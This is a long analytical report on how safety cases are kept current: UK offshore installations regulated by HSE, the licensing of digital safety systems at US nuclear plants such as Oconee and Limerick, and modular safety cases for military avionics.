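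Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended in 1990 that the operator or owner of every offshore installation prepare a safety case and submit it to the regulator for acceptance. Regulations made in 1992 put this into law. According to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), companies had until 30 November 1995 to get their cases accepted, after which it was illegal to run an installation without an accepted case.

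### From resubmission to continuous revision

The 1992 regulations required a new safety case every three years, as well as other submissions during an installation's life. HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020) estimates that a production platform would have made about 16 submissions in a typical 25-year life. Under the 2005 regulations, which took effect in April 2006, it would make six.

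HSE dropped the three-yearly resubmission so that its staff, who were spending much of their time assessing documents, could spend more time on inspections. It also wanted companies to get more value from their safety cases, which it thought had been something of an "academic exercise to satisfy the regulator".

Since 2006 each installation has had one safety case for its whole life, and the dutyholder has had three duties:

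- to revise the case whenever necessary, so that it matches the installation
- to submit any "material change" to HSE for acceptance
- to carry out a "thorough review" of the whole case at least every five years, and send the regulator a summary within 28 days of finishing

New regulations in 2015 kept all three. They implemented a European directive that followed the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion in the Gulf of Mexico, which killed 11 workers. The directive drew heavily on the British system, so the main changes for British operators were additions, such as a requirement to cover environmental hazards. The 2005 regulations now apply only to estuaries and other internal waters, where there are no installations.

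There is a little evidence that less assessment left HSE more time for inspection. HSE's *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022) shows that it assessed 134 safety case submissions in 2018 and 84 in 2019, after companies had finished moving to the 2015 rules. Inspections rose from 126 to 174 over the same period. Both figures then fell during the pandemic, to 57 submissions and 114 inspections in 2021.

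HSE no longer rereads the whole case at regular intervals. When a dutyholder submits a material change, HSE assesses only the parts of the case that cover it, according to HSE's *Thorough Reviews*. If a dutyholder submits a change to install a faster pump one year and another to relocate the control room the next, HSE might never consider the two together and relies on the dutyholder to do so.

### What counts as a material change

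HSE describes material changes as "significant changes", which leaves the dutyholder to judge what is significant. Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *The Offshore Thorough Review Process And Summaries Inspection Guide* (2019) gives some examples of changes in circumstances that could lead to a submission. (The Offshore Major Accident Regulator is a partnership between HSE and the government's offshore environmental regulator.) They are:

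- a new major accident hazard
- a large-scale conversion of the process equipment
- early decommissioning
- a major change in the conditions of the oil or gas reservoir
- a major change in the stability of the structure

All of these are hard to miss. The difficult cases are likely to be smaller, such as a replacement pump that the maintenance department regards as a like-for-like repair. In a 2019 survey of 14 HSE inspectors, two said that one benefit of the 2015 regulations was greater clarity about what counts as a material change, which suggests the earlier rules had left some doubt.

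HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, a guide for inspectors, covers mobile drilling rigs that companies convert to produce oil. The owner can revise the rig's existing safety case if the conversion is temporary and will last no more than 90 days. For longer production, the rig needs a new safety case.

According to the same guide, a company should submit its revision three months before starting a major modification. It may begin the work before HSE decides, but it may not operate the modified installation until HSE has accepted the revision. A company can also describe future modifications and state which parts of the case will stop being current when each one comes into use. This is sensible for long projects because readers can tell which description applies on a given date.

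According to the guide for inspectors, HSE's acceptance of a case "does not mean that the installation is safe" and involves no verification. HSE bases its decision on the document and any clarifications, so it could accept a case whose description was already out of date when it was submitted. Knowingly submitting an inaccurate case is a serious breach, but inspectors should not take enforcement action for oversights or details that pose no serious risk.

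### What a thorough review should catch

The thorough review is meant to give confidence that the whole case is still "fundamentally sound". According to the Offshore Major Accident Regulator's guide, reviewers should re-examine the case's basic assumptions, taking account of modifications, ageing, staffing and new knowledge. The guide also suggests considering the cumulative effect of all changes made in the past five years, including those too small to have needed HSE's acceptance.

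The guide gives examples of how an offshore safety case goes out of date. Wells start to produce more hydrogen sulphide, which corrodes pipes. Temporary repairs stay in place with no date for restoring the original design. Operators leave alarms or automatic shutdowns overridden for long periods. The company removes an escape route or asks one person to fill two safety-critical roles.

Inspectors judge a review by a set of questions. It would count against a review if, for example, the reviewers were the same people who routinely maintain the case, or had not consulted the workers' safety representatives. It would also count against it if they had checked a modified piece of safety equipment but not the equipment that depends on it, or if the summary did not say which new standards they considered and what difference these made.

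Scores run from 10 (exemplary) to 60 (unacceptable). At 40 (poor), the inspector would normally send an enforcement letter or a formal notice. The guide has space to explain what each score means for a thorough review, but the 2021 version has only the template's placeholder text there, so two inspectors could easily give the same review different scores.

The regulator acknowledges the summary of each review and may decide to inspect, but it does not assess or accept the review. HSE can also order a review at any time, and says it is most likely to do so if it fears that the case does not reflect "the true situation on the installation". This power is useful, but HSE first has to find a reason for concern.

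### The weight of a lifeboat passenger

In November 2022 HSE inspected North Cormorant, a North Sea platform run by Taqa. The platform's manager and the coxswain were not confident that the lifeboats could hold the stated number of people. Taqa had last reviewed this in 2011, when it assumed an average weight of 98 kg. At the time of the inspection, 27 of the 50 crew members weighed between 98 and 142 kg, according to Energy Voice (2023), which obtained HSE's letter through a freedom of information request.

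HSE thought the larger passengers would probably need more room than the seats allowed, and recommended loading tests. Taqa said there had always been enough lifeboat capacity for everyone on board. It still revised the maximum number of people on the platform, using weights measured there, and held more practice sessions in loading the boats.

Nobody had modified the lifeboats, so reviewers had to catch the change in the crew's weight at the five-yearly reviews. At least two reviews were due between 2011 and 2022, and HSE had published guidance on large people in lifeboats in 2008. The workers' weights were probably easy to get, because heliports weigh offshore workers before their flights. But a reviewer who followed the regulator's list of examples would have checked for changes in the number of people on board and might not have thought of their weight.

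The error could also matter more than it first appears. If the average passenger is 10 kg heavier than the safety case assumes, a boat with 50 people carries an extra half-tonne.

The industry has since adopted a weight limit. Workers weighing more than 124 kg were to be barred from going offshore from 1 November 2026, according to *Offshore Major Accident Hazard Advisory Committee (OMAHAC)* (Wilson, 2025), the minutes of a meeting of regulators, trade bodies and unions. The limit deals with people who are too large for a seat, but it does less to control the total weight. Companies will have to keep checking the average, because 50 people of 110 kg would all be under the limit and still be much heavier than Taqa assumed in 2011.

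### What inspectors find elsewhere

HSE's inspectors score each topic they cover on a visit. The table combines HSE's figures for 2020 and 2021 with those for 2024, which Moore (2025) summarises in *Nearly One-Third of Offshore Safety Checks Fail to Meet Standards*.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 157 | 114 | 125 |
| Topic scores | 314 | 332 | 477 |
| Share scored poor or worse | 34% | 26% | 30% |
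| Breaches recorded | 899 | 752 | 616 |
| Formal enforcement notices | 26 | 28 | 23 |

The number of breaches has not fallen steadily. Energy Voice reports that HSE recorded 1,083 in 2022, the most since 2018. HSE concentrates on companies with poor records, which probably raises the share of poor scores.

These figures are weak evidence of how many safety cases are out of date. The 2021 report lists scores for 18 topics, including maintenance, lifting equipment and noise, but not for the safety case or the thorough review. The closest category in its count of 752 breaches is management of change, with 18, compared with 141 for maintenance. Inspectors probably recorded some badly controlled modifications under other categories, since an inspector who finds the wrong valve could reasonably record a problem with the plant's integrity.

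Two consultants at Salus Technical, a process safety firm, counted 1,062 breaches in 147 inspection letters that HSE sent to 56 dutyholders (Jamieson and Yasinskiy, 2023, *Revealing weak signals of potential Major Accidents in the North Sea*). HSE cited the safety case regulations just over 50 times, or for roughly one breach in 20, and the regulations on fire, explosion and emergency response more than 260 times.

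Inspectors repeatedly found that companies had not followed their management of change procedures after modifying hardware and software, and that staff had developed their own rules and workarounds. Another recurring finding concerned safety equipment that had stopped meeting its performance standard. The company should then assess whether it can keep operating and for how long, but some had made no assessment, and others had based the time limit on how long the repair would take instead of on the risk. Salus Technical sells services that deal with such problems, but HSE's inspectors recorded them.

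A safety case assumes that the equipment works, so a long maintenance backlog can put it out of date without anyone modifying anything. The 28 letters that Energy Voice obtained contain several examples:

- EnQuest's Magnus platform had 17,800 hours of overdue safety-critical maintenance.
- NEO Energy's GP3 production vessel had 123 temporary repairs, all on systems critical to safety or the environment.
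- On TotalEnergies' Dunbar platform, a system for dousing fires with water had failed a test, and staff put it back into service without retesting its flow rate.
- On Perenco's INDE 23C platform, independent verifiers had made a dozen recommendations about the safety case, and Perenco had not carried them out a year later.

The Perenco letter is the most direct evidence, because someone had reported the shortfalls and the company had not fixed them. Perenco said it checks outside findings against its own assessments and deals with them. None of the 28 letters was a formal enforcement notice. HSE normally writes to the company first, and the letters cannot show how many of the problems would have justified stronger action.

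HSE has also found a gap in safety cases that may affect many platforms. On some fixed installations, the highest waves in an extreme storm could reach the underside of the deck. HSE asked the operators of these platforms for severe weather action plans and had received them all by November 2025. Wilson notes that HSE also expected some operators to submit material changes, because they had never declared such plans in their safety cases. Those operators may already have had good arrangements for storms, but if a safety case does not mention a precaution, a manager who wants to change or drop it cannot easily see that the platform's safety depends on it.

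### What the official cost figures cover

HSE's 1995 evaluation put the industry's cost of complying with the 1992 regulations at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, at the lower end of HSE's forecast of £1.2 billion to £2 billion. Researchers from Aberdeen University's commercial arm surveyed 21 companies and tried to exclude other spending prompted by Piper Alpha, such as new emergency shutdown valves. The figure covers writing the first safety cases and doing remedial work on the installations, so it includes little or nothing for later upkeep.

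The move to the 2015 regulations is closer to maintenance, because companies were revising cases they already had. HSE forecast that 386 installations would move, at a cost of £66 million. The actual figures were 320 installations and £43 million, according to HSE's review of the evidence, *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* (Burger, 2019). The average cost per installation was about £134,000, compared with a forecast of £171,000. About half of the £23 million difference came from the smaller number of installations and half from the lower cost of each. HSE also charged companies about £2.6 million for assessing the revised cases, or £8,000 per installation.

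HSE's *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)*, the accompanying cost analysis, breaks the sum down. The table shows its best estimates for a production installation.

| One-off cost per installation | Forecast | Revised after the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Extending independent checks of critical equipment | £68,000 | £45,000 |
| Adding to the safety case and reviewing all of it | £30,000 | £30,000 |
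| Explaining the changes to staff | £35,000 | £23,000 |
| Emergency response arrangements | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Safety and environmental management system | £9,100 | £11,000 |
| Share of a company-wide accident prevention policy | £15,000 | £11,000 |

The safety case itself cost about £10,000 for drilling rigs and other installations that do not produce oil or gas, a third as much as for production platforms.

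Writing accounted for about £44,000 of the forecast, or a quarter of the total. This included the £30,000 and the smaller sums for describing the other items in the safety case. Most of the rest was for things that the case had to describe, such as the extra equipment checks. A company that budgets only for editing the document will probably underestimate the cost of an update.

The £30,000 figure is the best available guide to the cost of revising and rechecking a whole offshore safety case, but it is uncertain. Only 12 companies answered the question, and the two that offered their own figures said £20,000 and £80,000. The £30,000 is near the top of the Department for Transport's range for a railway company's three-yearly review, though the railway figures are more than a decade older. Companies with several platforms generally found some of the other items cheaper after the first platform,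 because they could reuse the work.

HSE did not evaluate the continuing costs of the 2015 rules because companies had finished moving to them only in the summer of 2018, and HSE thought their spending had not yet settled. Its analysis therefore gives no figure for the cost of a routine thorough review or an ordinary material change.

That is a large omission, because revisions make up most of the work in a mature industry. In Australia, which also requires safety cases offshore, companies submitted 728 revisions and 151 new cases between 2015 and 2024, according to the *Annual Data Tables* (2025) of NOPSEMA, the offshore regulator. A rough check supports HSE's estimate for Britain of six submissions per installation in 25 years. That rate would mean about 77 a year from 320 installations, and HSE assessed an average of 75 a year from 2019 to 2021. The number of submissions is therefore fairly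 well known, but their cost is not.

### Longer cases and fewer readers

Most people who work with offshore safety cases support them. Burger reports that 20 of 21 dutyholders, 12 of 14 workers' safety representatives and 13 of 14 inspectors thought a safety case the most effective way to control major accident hazards. These were small samples of people who chose to reply, but the agreement is notable because the dutyholders pay for the system.

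Dutyholders complained mainly about length. Safety cases had kept growing, and some were more than 1,000 pages long. Dutyholders said they had to give more detail than before and that there was more duplication. One thought most of a case of over 300 pages was "superfluous detail" that the regulator had demanded. Another said that "few people read" the safety case. The size of the document put workers off.

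Workers can spot some changes without reading the safety case, as the manager and the coxswain did with the lifeboats on North Cormorant. They are much less likely to notice that a pump or an escape route no longer matches its description on page 700 of the document.

The complaint dates back to at least the 1995 evaluation, in which many managers called the process unduly bureaucratic, and one objected to producing separate safety cases for installations of identical design.

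Overall, HSE left the rules unchanged. Burger found no opportunity to reduce the burden on business for the time being. The industry was broadly happy with a system it had helped design, and the regulations implemented a European directive, which limited what HSE could change. HSE would return to the problems at its next review, five years later.

The directive justifies keeping the regulations more than it justifies accepting 1,000-page documents. If the dutyholders are right that inspectors ask for too much description, HSE could ask for less without changing the law. It might be reluctant to, because it accepts safety cases without checking them on the platform and so relies on what they contain. Companies cannot operate without HSE's acceptance, so they have good reason to include too much.

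## Digital control systems at US nuclear plants: the cost of getting a change approved

Some owners of US nuclear plants have responded to a demanding regulator by leaving old equipment in place, whereas offshore companies write longer safety cases. The clearest example is the reactor protection system, which reads sensors for temperature, pressure and power and automatically shuts the reactor down when a reading approaches a limit. A related system starts the emergency cooling.

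All 104 US reactors operating in 2011 were designed with analogue equipment for these jobs, according to Nuclear News' *Duke Upgrades to Digital I&C at Oconee* (2011). Spare parts for that equipment were getting harder to find. Digital replacements can test themselves and warn operators before a component fails, but they also undermine an assumption in the plant's safety analysis.

### Four channels, one program

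The new protection system at Oconee, a three-reactor plant in South Carolina, has four channels, and any two of them can shut a reactor down. If each channel had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing when needed, and the channels failed independently, three or more would fail together about once in 250 million demands.

Now suppose all four channels run the same program, and there is one chance in 10,000 that it contains an error which the emergency triggers. The system would then fail about once in 10,000 demands, or 25,000 times as often. Adding more channels that run the same program would not prevent this kind of failure, which is called a common-cause failure.

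Such a failure occurred on the Ariane 5 rocket, when the same error shut down both guidance computers, which ran identical software, within a fraction of a second. In 1994, engineers at the Turkey Point nuclear plant in Florida found an error in the software that starts emergency equipment in sequence after an accident. During certain self-tests, the software could have failed to respond to a real emergency signal, and both reactors had the same flaw.

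Analogue channels can share a design error too, but they are simpler, so engineers can test more of their possible behaviour. They also have decades of failure records. Software fails when it meets a combination of inputs that its writers handled wrongly, rather than from wear, and nobody knows how many such combinations exist. To show with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in 10,000 demands, engineers would need about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure. If 100 reactors with identical software each shut down automatically once a year, collecting that many real demands would take 300 years.

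Under a policy the NRC adopted in 1993, the licensee has to assume that the software fails in every channel at once and show that different equipment or an operator could still deal with each accident in its safety analysis. Engineers call this a diversity and defence-in-depth analysis. Duke Energy, which owns Oconee, added separate analogue circuits there that can start the high-pressure and low-pressure water injection. Nuclear News reports that simulator training and testing showed that such backups can change how operators should run the plant.

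### Why the upgrade needs a licence amendment

The "different result" criterion in 10 CFR 50.59 is the first obstacle. An FSAR typically considers the failure of one channel, which the others make up for. An engineer who cannot rule out a software error in all four channels has to consider the reactor failing to shut down automatically, which is a different result. It is also hard to show that any increase in risk is minimal without a failure probability for the software, so NRC's 2026 proposal on numerical estimates may help less here than with pumps and valves.

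Any change to a plant's technical specifications also requires a licence amendment, and Duke told the NRC that its new system required such a change at Oconee. Power Magazine reports that Duke could upgrade digital controls that had no safety function without changing its licence.

Since nobody can measure how often the software will fail, the NRC judges it largely by how its developers worked. A working draft of NRC guidance gives three grounds for accepting safety software: the developers had acceptable plans, they followed the plans, and the process produced acceptable results. An applicant therefore has to document the whole development process as well as the finished product.

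### Oconee: 29,695 pages

Duke's managers approved the Oconee project in 2003. That year Duke sent the NRC its analysis of a common software failure before the main application, hoping to get it approved sooner.

Accounts of Duke's first application differ. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Duke submitted it in 2006 but withdrew it because NRC wanted to review final documents and the supplier was still designing the plant-specific hardware and software. 李 (2010), an engineer at Taiwan's state power company, visited Oconee and its supplier, Areva. The resulting report, *美國 Oconee 核能電廠安全儀控系統數位化更新經驗*, dates the application to 2005 and attributes the withdrawal to NRC's inexperience and unclear requirements. Both explanations could be true, but 李 got much of this information from Areva, which had an interest in blaming NRC.

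Duke applied again on 31 January 2008, and NRC approved the change on 28 January 2010. In those two years NRC asked 128 questions, 35 of them about cyber security, and carried out five audits. Duke submitted 158 documents totalling 29,695 pages.

Some of this work resulted from the design. NRC had approved Areva's digital platform in 2000, but the staff had to examine how Oconee's version differed. The channels also exchanged data with each other and with a maintenance computer that was not part of the safety system. NRC had 20 recommendations for such communications, and Oconee's design departed from three. NRC accepted all three after a closer review, one of them because Duke agreed to control it through operating procedures. The staff complained that the application lacked enough detail to settle these points quickly.

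Other work resulted from NRC changing its mind. Areva had a simulation tool that could find software errors early in development. In August 2008 NRC decided that the tool needed its own review, which would have delayed approval, so Duke dropped the tool and tested the software in the factory on the finished equipment. The factory tests took seven weeks and produced 56 defect reports, three of them for software errors. NRC's decision may have been sound, since a faulty test tool can hide errors, but it meant engineers looked for software errors later, when they cost more to fix.

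By June 2009 Duke had spent more than $100 million and still had no approval, because NRC would decide only after the factory tests. Ron Jones, a Duke vice president, told the commissioners that if Duke had known at the start what it knew by then, "We would not go down this path." He said he did not know whether Duke would do the same at its other plants (NRC, *Briefing on Digital Instrumentation and Control*, 2009).

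After the approval, NRC still had a list of 40 items for inspectors to check. The designers had not fully considered how operators would test the system while keeping it working, and NRC missed this in its review because Duke had not yet written the test procedures. Duke installed the system at Unit 1 in spring 2011 and planned to do the other two units by 2013. Nuclear News gives the cost as $250 million.

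### Wolf Creek and Diablo Canyon

A smaller project at Wolf Creek in Kansas had similar difficulties. It replaced the controls for the valves that isolate the main steam and feedwater pipes, and NRC approved it in March 2009. The company submitted more than 7,000 pages, including the résumés of the supplier's design team. Terry Garrett, its head of engineering, told the commissioners that by the halfway point, turning back would have cost as much as going on. The company did some of the paperwork so that NRC would review the technology once and later uses of it might not need an amendment.

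At the 2009 meeting, Commissioner Dale Klein worried that digital equipment would become obsolete faster than analogue equipment and need approval more often. Diablo Canyon in California already had a digital protection system, installed in the early 1990s. Its owner, PG&E, applied to replace it in October 2011, when it was less than 20 years old. Much of the analogue equipment at other plants was older.

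The NRC approved the new system in December 2016, after more than five years. By then PG&E had announced that it would close the plant's two reactors in 2024 and 2025, which left little time to recover the cost. California later extended the plant's life, but PG&E could not have planned on that in 2016.

### Three reforms

In 2016 the NRC's staff proposed a plan to clarify the rules for digital equipment. Two changes followed in 2018, and a third in 2023.

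The first was the alternate review process, which addressed Duke's complaint about spending money before approval. In the ordinary process, the licensee applies while still developing the system and sends more documents as it finishes them, some only 12 months before it wants a decision. NRC waits for the factory tests before deciding. In the alternate process, the licensee submits a complete description of the design at the start, and NRC can approve it before the supplier has built and tested the whole system. The licensee must use a platform that NRC has already approved and have a plan for supervising the supplier.

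The second reform was guidance on lower-risk upgrades. It lets a licensee argue in writing, without giving a failure probability, that a common-cause failure is sufficiently unlikely. The argument can be based on the simplicity of the design, the quality of the development process and the equipment's record elsewhere. If the argument is sound, the licensee can make the change under 50.59 without an amendment. The guidance was meant for equipment such as pump or ventilation controls, and excludes replacing a whole reactor protection system.

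The third was a revision of the 1993 policy. In May 2023 the commissioners decided that applicants could use risk estimates to argue that a particular common-cause failure needs less protection, or protection other than a separate backup system. The industry had asked for this at the 2009 meeting, but NRC's chairman replied that both his staff and the agency's independent advisory committee thought the methods were not good enough.

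### Limerick: one request becomes three

The Limerick plant in Pennsylvania was the first large test of the alternate process. Its owner, Constellation, wanted to combine the analogue systems that shut down the reactors, isolate the containment and start the emergency cooling into a single digital system for each of the plant's two reactors. World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project* puts the cost at $167 million. The Department of Energy agreed to contribute $50 million because other utilities were reluctant to go first.

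The department's Idaho National Laboratory worked on the project and recorded what the licensing involved. *Safety-Related Instrumentation and Control Pilot Upgrade* (Hunton, England and colleagues, 2023) describes where the effort went but gives no total in hours. Five of the seven authors worked for Constellation, so the report presents the applicant's view, though it openly describes the applicant's mistakes.

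In February 2022, seven months before the main application, Constellation sent NRC its analysis of common-cause failure, hoping NRC would then be able to finish the main review in under 17 months. NRC replied with 37 questions and 14 requests for documents, then added seven questions it had accidentally left out. Answering them took engineers away from the design. The early exchange helped Constellation understand what NRC wanted, but NRC did not shorten its schedule. Hunton and colleagues suspect that the exchange made the review longer.

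Some of the work resulted from misunderstandings between Constellation and NRC. Constellation planned to use fewer sensors, since systems that used to have their own could now share them. After a meeting in June 2021, it believed that NRC understood the plan and had no objection in principle. It then learned that this was wrong and had to prepare a more detailed explanation for another meeting in October. Constellation also spent a lot of time preparing a draft application for NRC to comment on, but never sent it.

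The alternate process also left out the control room, where the usual requirements still applied even though the decision on the electronics came earlier. Screens would replace many switches and dials, so NRC had to be satisfied that operators could still do their jobs in time. Engineers normally establish this late in a project, by watching crews use the finished displays in a simulator. NRC told Constellation that these human factors would determine how soon it could finish the review.

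Constellation had planned to make one request but made three. In the second, submitted in February 2023, it asked for permission to start dismantling a backup shutdown system 30 days before the refuelling outage, and for a decision within a year. *Constellation Energy Generation LLC; Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2; Exemption* (2024), the NRC notice granting the necessary exemption, came out in November 2024.

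The third request shows how widely a change can affect a plant's safety documents. The NRC had allowed Limerick to calculate how long it could keep running with certain equipment out of service, based on its current risk. The new protection system made some of those calculations obsolete, and Constellation could not redo them until it had a detailed design. In the main application, it went back to fixed time limits, and it planned to request the calculated ones again in December 2023. Constellation's *License Amendment Request to Reinstate and Apply Risk Informed Completion Time* (2026) is dated July 2026, two and a half years later than planned.

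Constellation submitted the main application on 26 September 2022, and NRC approved it on 2 January 2026. The approval, NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026), lists 30 supplementary letters and includes formal questions numbered up to at least 41. One letter replaced the entire application because Constellation had mistakenly included confidential information in the public parts.

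The approval lets Constellation replace some manual tests with the system's self-diagnosis. NRC kept the manual tests for certain input and output modules because self-diagnosis cannot reveal a fault in them. NRC also let Constellation wait until after the approval to finish testing whether the hardware can withstand earthquakes, heat and electrical interference, provided it finishes before restarting each reactor with the new system.

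### Did the reforms make reviews shorter?

The table also includes a project at Waterford 3 in Louisiana, which was earlier and much smaller and used the alternate process. That project replaced computers that calculate how close the reactor core is to its limits.

| Plant | What the owner replaced | Review process | Applied | Approved | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oconee | Two analogue protection systems | Ordinary, with guidance still in draft | January 2008 | January 2010 | 24 |
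| Diablo Canyon | An older digital protection system | Ordinary | October 2011 | December 2016 | 62 |
| Waterford 3 | Core protection computers | Alternate | July 2020 | August 2021 | 13 |
| Limerick | Several analogue systems, combined into one | Alternate | September 2022 | January 2026 | 39 |

The alternate process seems to have worked for Waterford, though NRC would probably have reviewed such a limited change fairly quickly anyway. It had approved the same platform for similar computers at Palo Verde in Arizona in 2003. Hunton and colleagues say that settling questions early through a shared list worked well at Waterford but may not suit a project the size of Limerick.

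Approval took less time at Limerick than at Diablo Canyon. It took longer than at Oconee, or less time if Oconee's count starts with its withdrawn application. The Limerick system also replaced more functions than Oconee's. The four projects are too different for anyone to say how long Limerick would have taken under the old process.

Constellation had planned to finish the detailed design for the first Limerick reactor by autumn 2024 and install the system in April 2025. The NRC approved the system nine months after that planned installation date. The main benefit of the alternate process is getting a decision before the owner has committed most of the money. Constellation seems to have gained little from this, though it did not have to complete the hardware tests before approval.

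The cost per reactor also does not clearly show success. Oconee's $250 million, if it covers all three reactors, is about $83 million each, and Limerick's $167 million for two reactors is almost the same, at $83.5 million each. Prices rose by more than 40% between the two figures, so Limerick's cost is lower in real terms, but its figure is a budget, while Oconee's dates from after the first installation.

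NRC's fees were probably a small part of either total. NRC has charged roughly $300 an hour in recent years, so even a 20,000-hour review would cost about $6 million, less than 4% of Limerick's budget. The applicant's own work and the money tied up during a delay probably cost more.

The other two reforms are harder to judge. Upgrades under the 2018 guidance do not go to NRC for approval, so there are no review times to compare. NRC (2026) says operators have used existing flexibility to make targeted digital upgrades, but gives no number. A researcher could count them in the summaries of 50.59 changes that licensees must submit. Constellation applied before the 2023 policy came out, so Limerick is not a test of it.

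The NRC's revised targets allow up to 12 months to review an amendment, according to Mirion's *HIPS Safety I&C Platform* (2026), a presentation by a supplier of digital control systems. The Limerick review took more than three times as long.

### Does the burden make plants less safe?

The industry argues that slow, unpredictable reviews discourage owners from making plants safer. Its best evidence is that Jones and Garrett both doubted they would start again, and that 16 years passed between NRC's approvals of the Oconee and Limerick systems. Hunton, England and colleagues (2020), in *Safety-Related Instrumentation & Control Pilot Upgrade*, describe Oconee's "chilling effect" on other utilities. They also found that the cost of materials to keep the old equipment running was rising faster and faster.

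But utilities had other reasons to wait. Cheap natural gas had made nuclear plants less profitable, and several closed early. The Oconee project also went over budget and fell behind schedule, which would have worried other owners even if NRC had approved it quickly. Hunton and colleagues say that the old systems "have performed their functions admirably", so the economic reasons for replacing them have so far been stronger than the safety reasons. Keeping the old equipment also makes it easier to keep that part of the FSAR accurate, though ageing can eventually make it out of date, as happened with Hunterston's graphite.

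The NRC says that digital systems can fail in new ways and that the early applicants made its job harder. Anne Boland, who ran its engineering division at the time, told the commissioners that Wolf Creek's design followed much of the new guidance and so needed less review, whereas Oconee's departed from it in many places. The guidance came out after both companies had started designing, so Duke, Oconee's operator, could not have followed all of it, but it could have explained its design more fully in the application.

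It is less clear that the detailed review found dangerous errors. According to 李, NRC's audits at Oconee found problems with documents but none with the technology. The supplier's own factory tests revealed the three software errors. Still, a supplier that expects hard questions is likely to check its work more carefully. At Limerick, the supplier, Westinghouse, found an error in its analysis of common-cause failure while NRC was questioning it, and submitted a corrected version.

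The case for requiring a backup against software failure seems strong, because a backup costs far less than an accident would and nobody can show that the software is reliable enough without one. The case for having NRC's staff read 29,695 pages seems much weaker. Alex Marion of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, doubted that they had read them all, and suggested that they leave more of the detail to inspectors at the plant.

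Operating records could provide better evidence on ageing equipment. Oconee's reactors should by now have run for more than 40 reactor-years with the digital system. Someone could compare how often channels failed or shut a reactor down needlessly before and after the change, and do the same for similar plants that kept their analogue equipment. If the old equipment is failing more often each year, delaying its replacement makes plants less safe, and NRC ought to weigh that against the benefit of a longer review.

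Evidence on common-cause failure will take longer to collect. By 2009 the industry had compiled a database of about 300 problems with digital equipment and argued that it did not support NRC's concerns. NRC's staff were not persuaded, and Marion admitted that the database was not robust. A useful database would include near misses, such as an error that engineers find in every channel before an accident triggers it, and would record how many years each type of equipment had been running.

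The value of the review would be the easiest thing to measure. For each of NRC's numbered questions on Limerick, someone could record how long the answer took, whether NRC or Constellation caused the delay, and whether the answer led to a change in the design. If most of the answers changed only the documents, NRC could safely ask fewer questions next time.

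## Modular safety cases: an attempt to make updates cost less

When Constellation replaced the protection system at Limerick, it also had to redo calculations elsewhere in the plant's safety documents. British military avionics companies had a similar problem with aircraft software, and from the early 2000s they tried to solve it by writing safety cases in separate modules.

The companies worked through the Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium that dates from 1979 and includes BAE Systems and General Dynamics. When they analysed their own costs, they found that for all but the most trivial changes, the cost of recertification depended on the size and complexity of the whole system. For many changes it approached or exceeded the cost of the original certification, according to *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification* (Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues,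 2007). The paper gives no amounts, and its graph of the problem has no numbers on its axes.

The group wanted the cost to depend on the size of the change instead. Companies could then make small updates when they needed them, rather than saving them up for one large recertification.

New computer designs made this more urgent. Aircraft traditionally had a separate computer for each function, such as the autopilot, which limited how far a fault could spread (Rushby, *Modular Certification*). In integrated modular avionics, several functions share the same computers, and engineers can add or replace programs during the aircraft's life. Nicholson, Conmy and colleagues warned in 2000 that certifying such systems would be prohibitively expensive unless engineers could update the safety case a piece at a time (*Generating and Maintaining a Safety Argument for Integrated Modular Systems*).

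### Guarantees, dependencies and contracts

The method comes largely from Tim Kelly of the University of York, who had earlier written about safety case maintenance with McDermid. In *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, Kelly (2001) borrowed it from software engineering, where programmers can rewrite one module of a program without rereading the others, as long as the new version still does what the others rely on.

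Engineers first list the changes they expect during the system's life, such as new user requirements, corrections to known faults and replacements for obsolete hardware. They select those that are likely, large, frequent or important to safety, and draw the module boundaries so that each of these changes affects as few modules as possible. They have to compromise, because a boundary that keeps one change within a module may spread another over several.

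For each module of the safety case, the engineers write down what it guarantees and what it depends on. They match each dependency to a guarantee in another module and record the match in a safety case contract. For example, the module for an aircraft's programs might depend on the programs being unable to interfere with each other. The module for the computer might guarantee this because the computer keeps each program in its own partition of memory. If that guarantee covers only two of the partitions, the contract has to include that limit.

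The contract also removes the need for the first module to cite a particular claim in the second. Engineers who rewrite that claim then edit the second module and the contract, but not the first module.

After a modification, engineers re-assess the changed module and check its contracts. If the guarantees still hold, they do not re-assess the other modules. If one fails, they re-assess the module that depended on it, and continue until every contract holds again.

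### Ten modules at the chemical works

Suppose the safety case for the chemical works has ten modules: the pump, the tank and its vent, the alarm, the operators' response, the electricity supply, spill containment, fire prevention, training, the overflow argument and the site as a whole. Fifteen contracts join them. The pump module guarantees a flow of at most 100 litres a minute and a motor no larger than the present one. The overflow argument and the vent depend on the flow, and the electricity supply depends on the motor size, so the pump module has three of these contracts.

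Suppose re-assessing a module takes 40 hours and checking a contract takes four. If the safety case were undivided, the engineers would spend 400 hours re-assessing all of it after each change.

| Change | Modules re-assessed | Contracts checked | Hours, modular case | Hours, undivided case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pump of another make with the same flow and motor size | 1 | 3 | 52 | 400 |
| The 250-litre pump, with a larger motor | 6 | 12 | 288 | 400 |
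| A more flammable solvent | 10 | 15 | 460 | 400 |

The 250-litre pump breaks all three of the pump's contracts, so the engineers also have to re-assess the overflow argument, the tank and the electricity supply. Lowering the alarm to 5,000 litres then affects the alarm and the operators' response. The new solvent affects everything, and updating the modular case for it takes more work than updating a non-modular one because the engineers also have to check the contracts.

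If dividing the case took an extra 600 hours at the start, two changes like the first would save that much time, but it would take six like the second. A company that expects few changes, or mostly disruptive ones, might never make up the extra hours.

The 400-hour figure for an undivided case is probably too high, because sensible engineers would not redo the fire calculations for a pump with the same specification. But Kelly argues that without contracts it is difficult to justify leaving part of a case unexamined. The saving therefore depends on the regulator agreeing that a sound contract is a good enough reason to do so.

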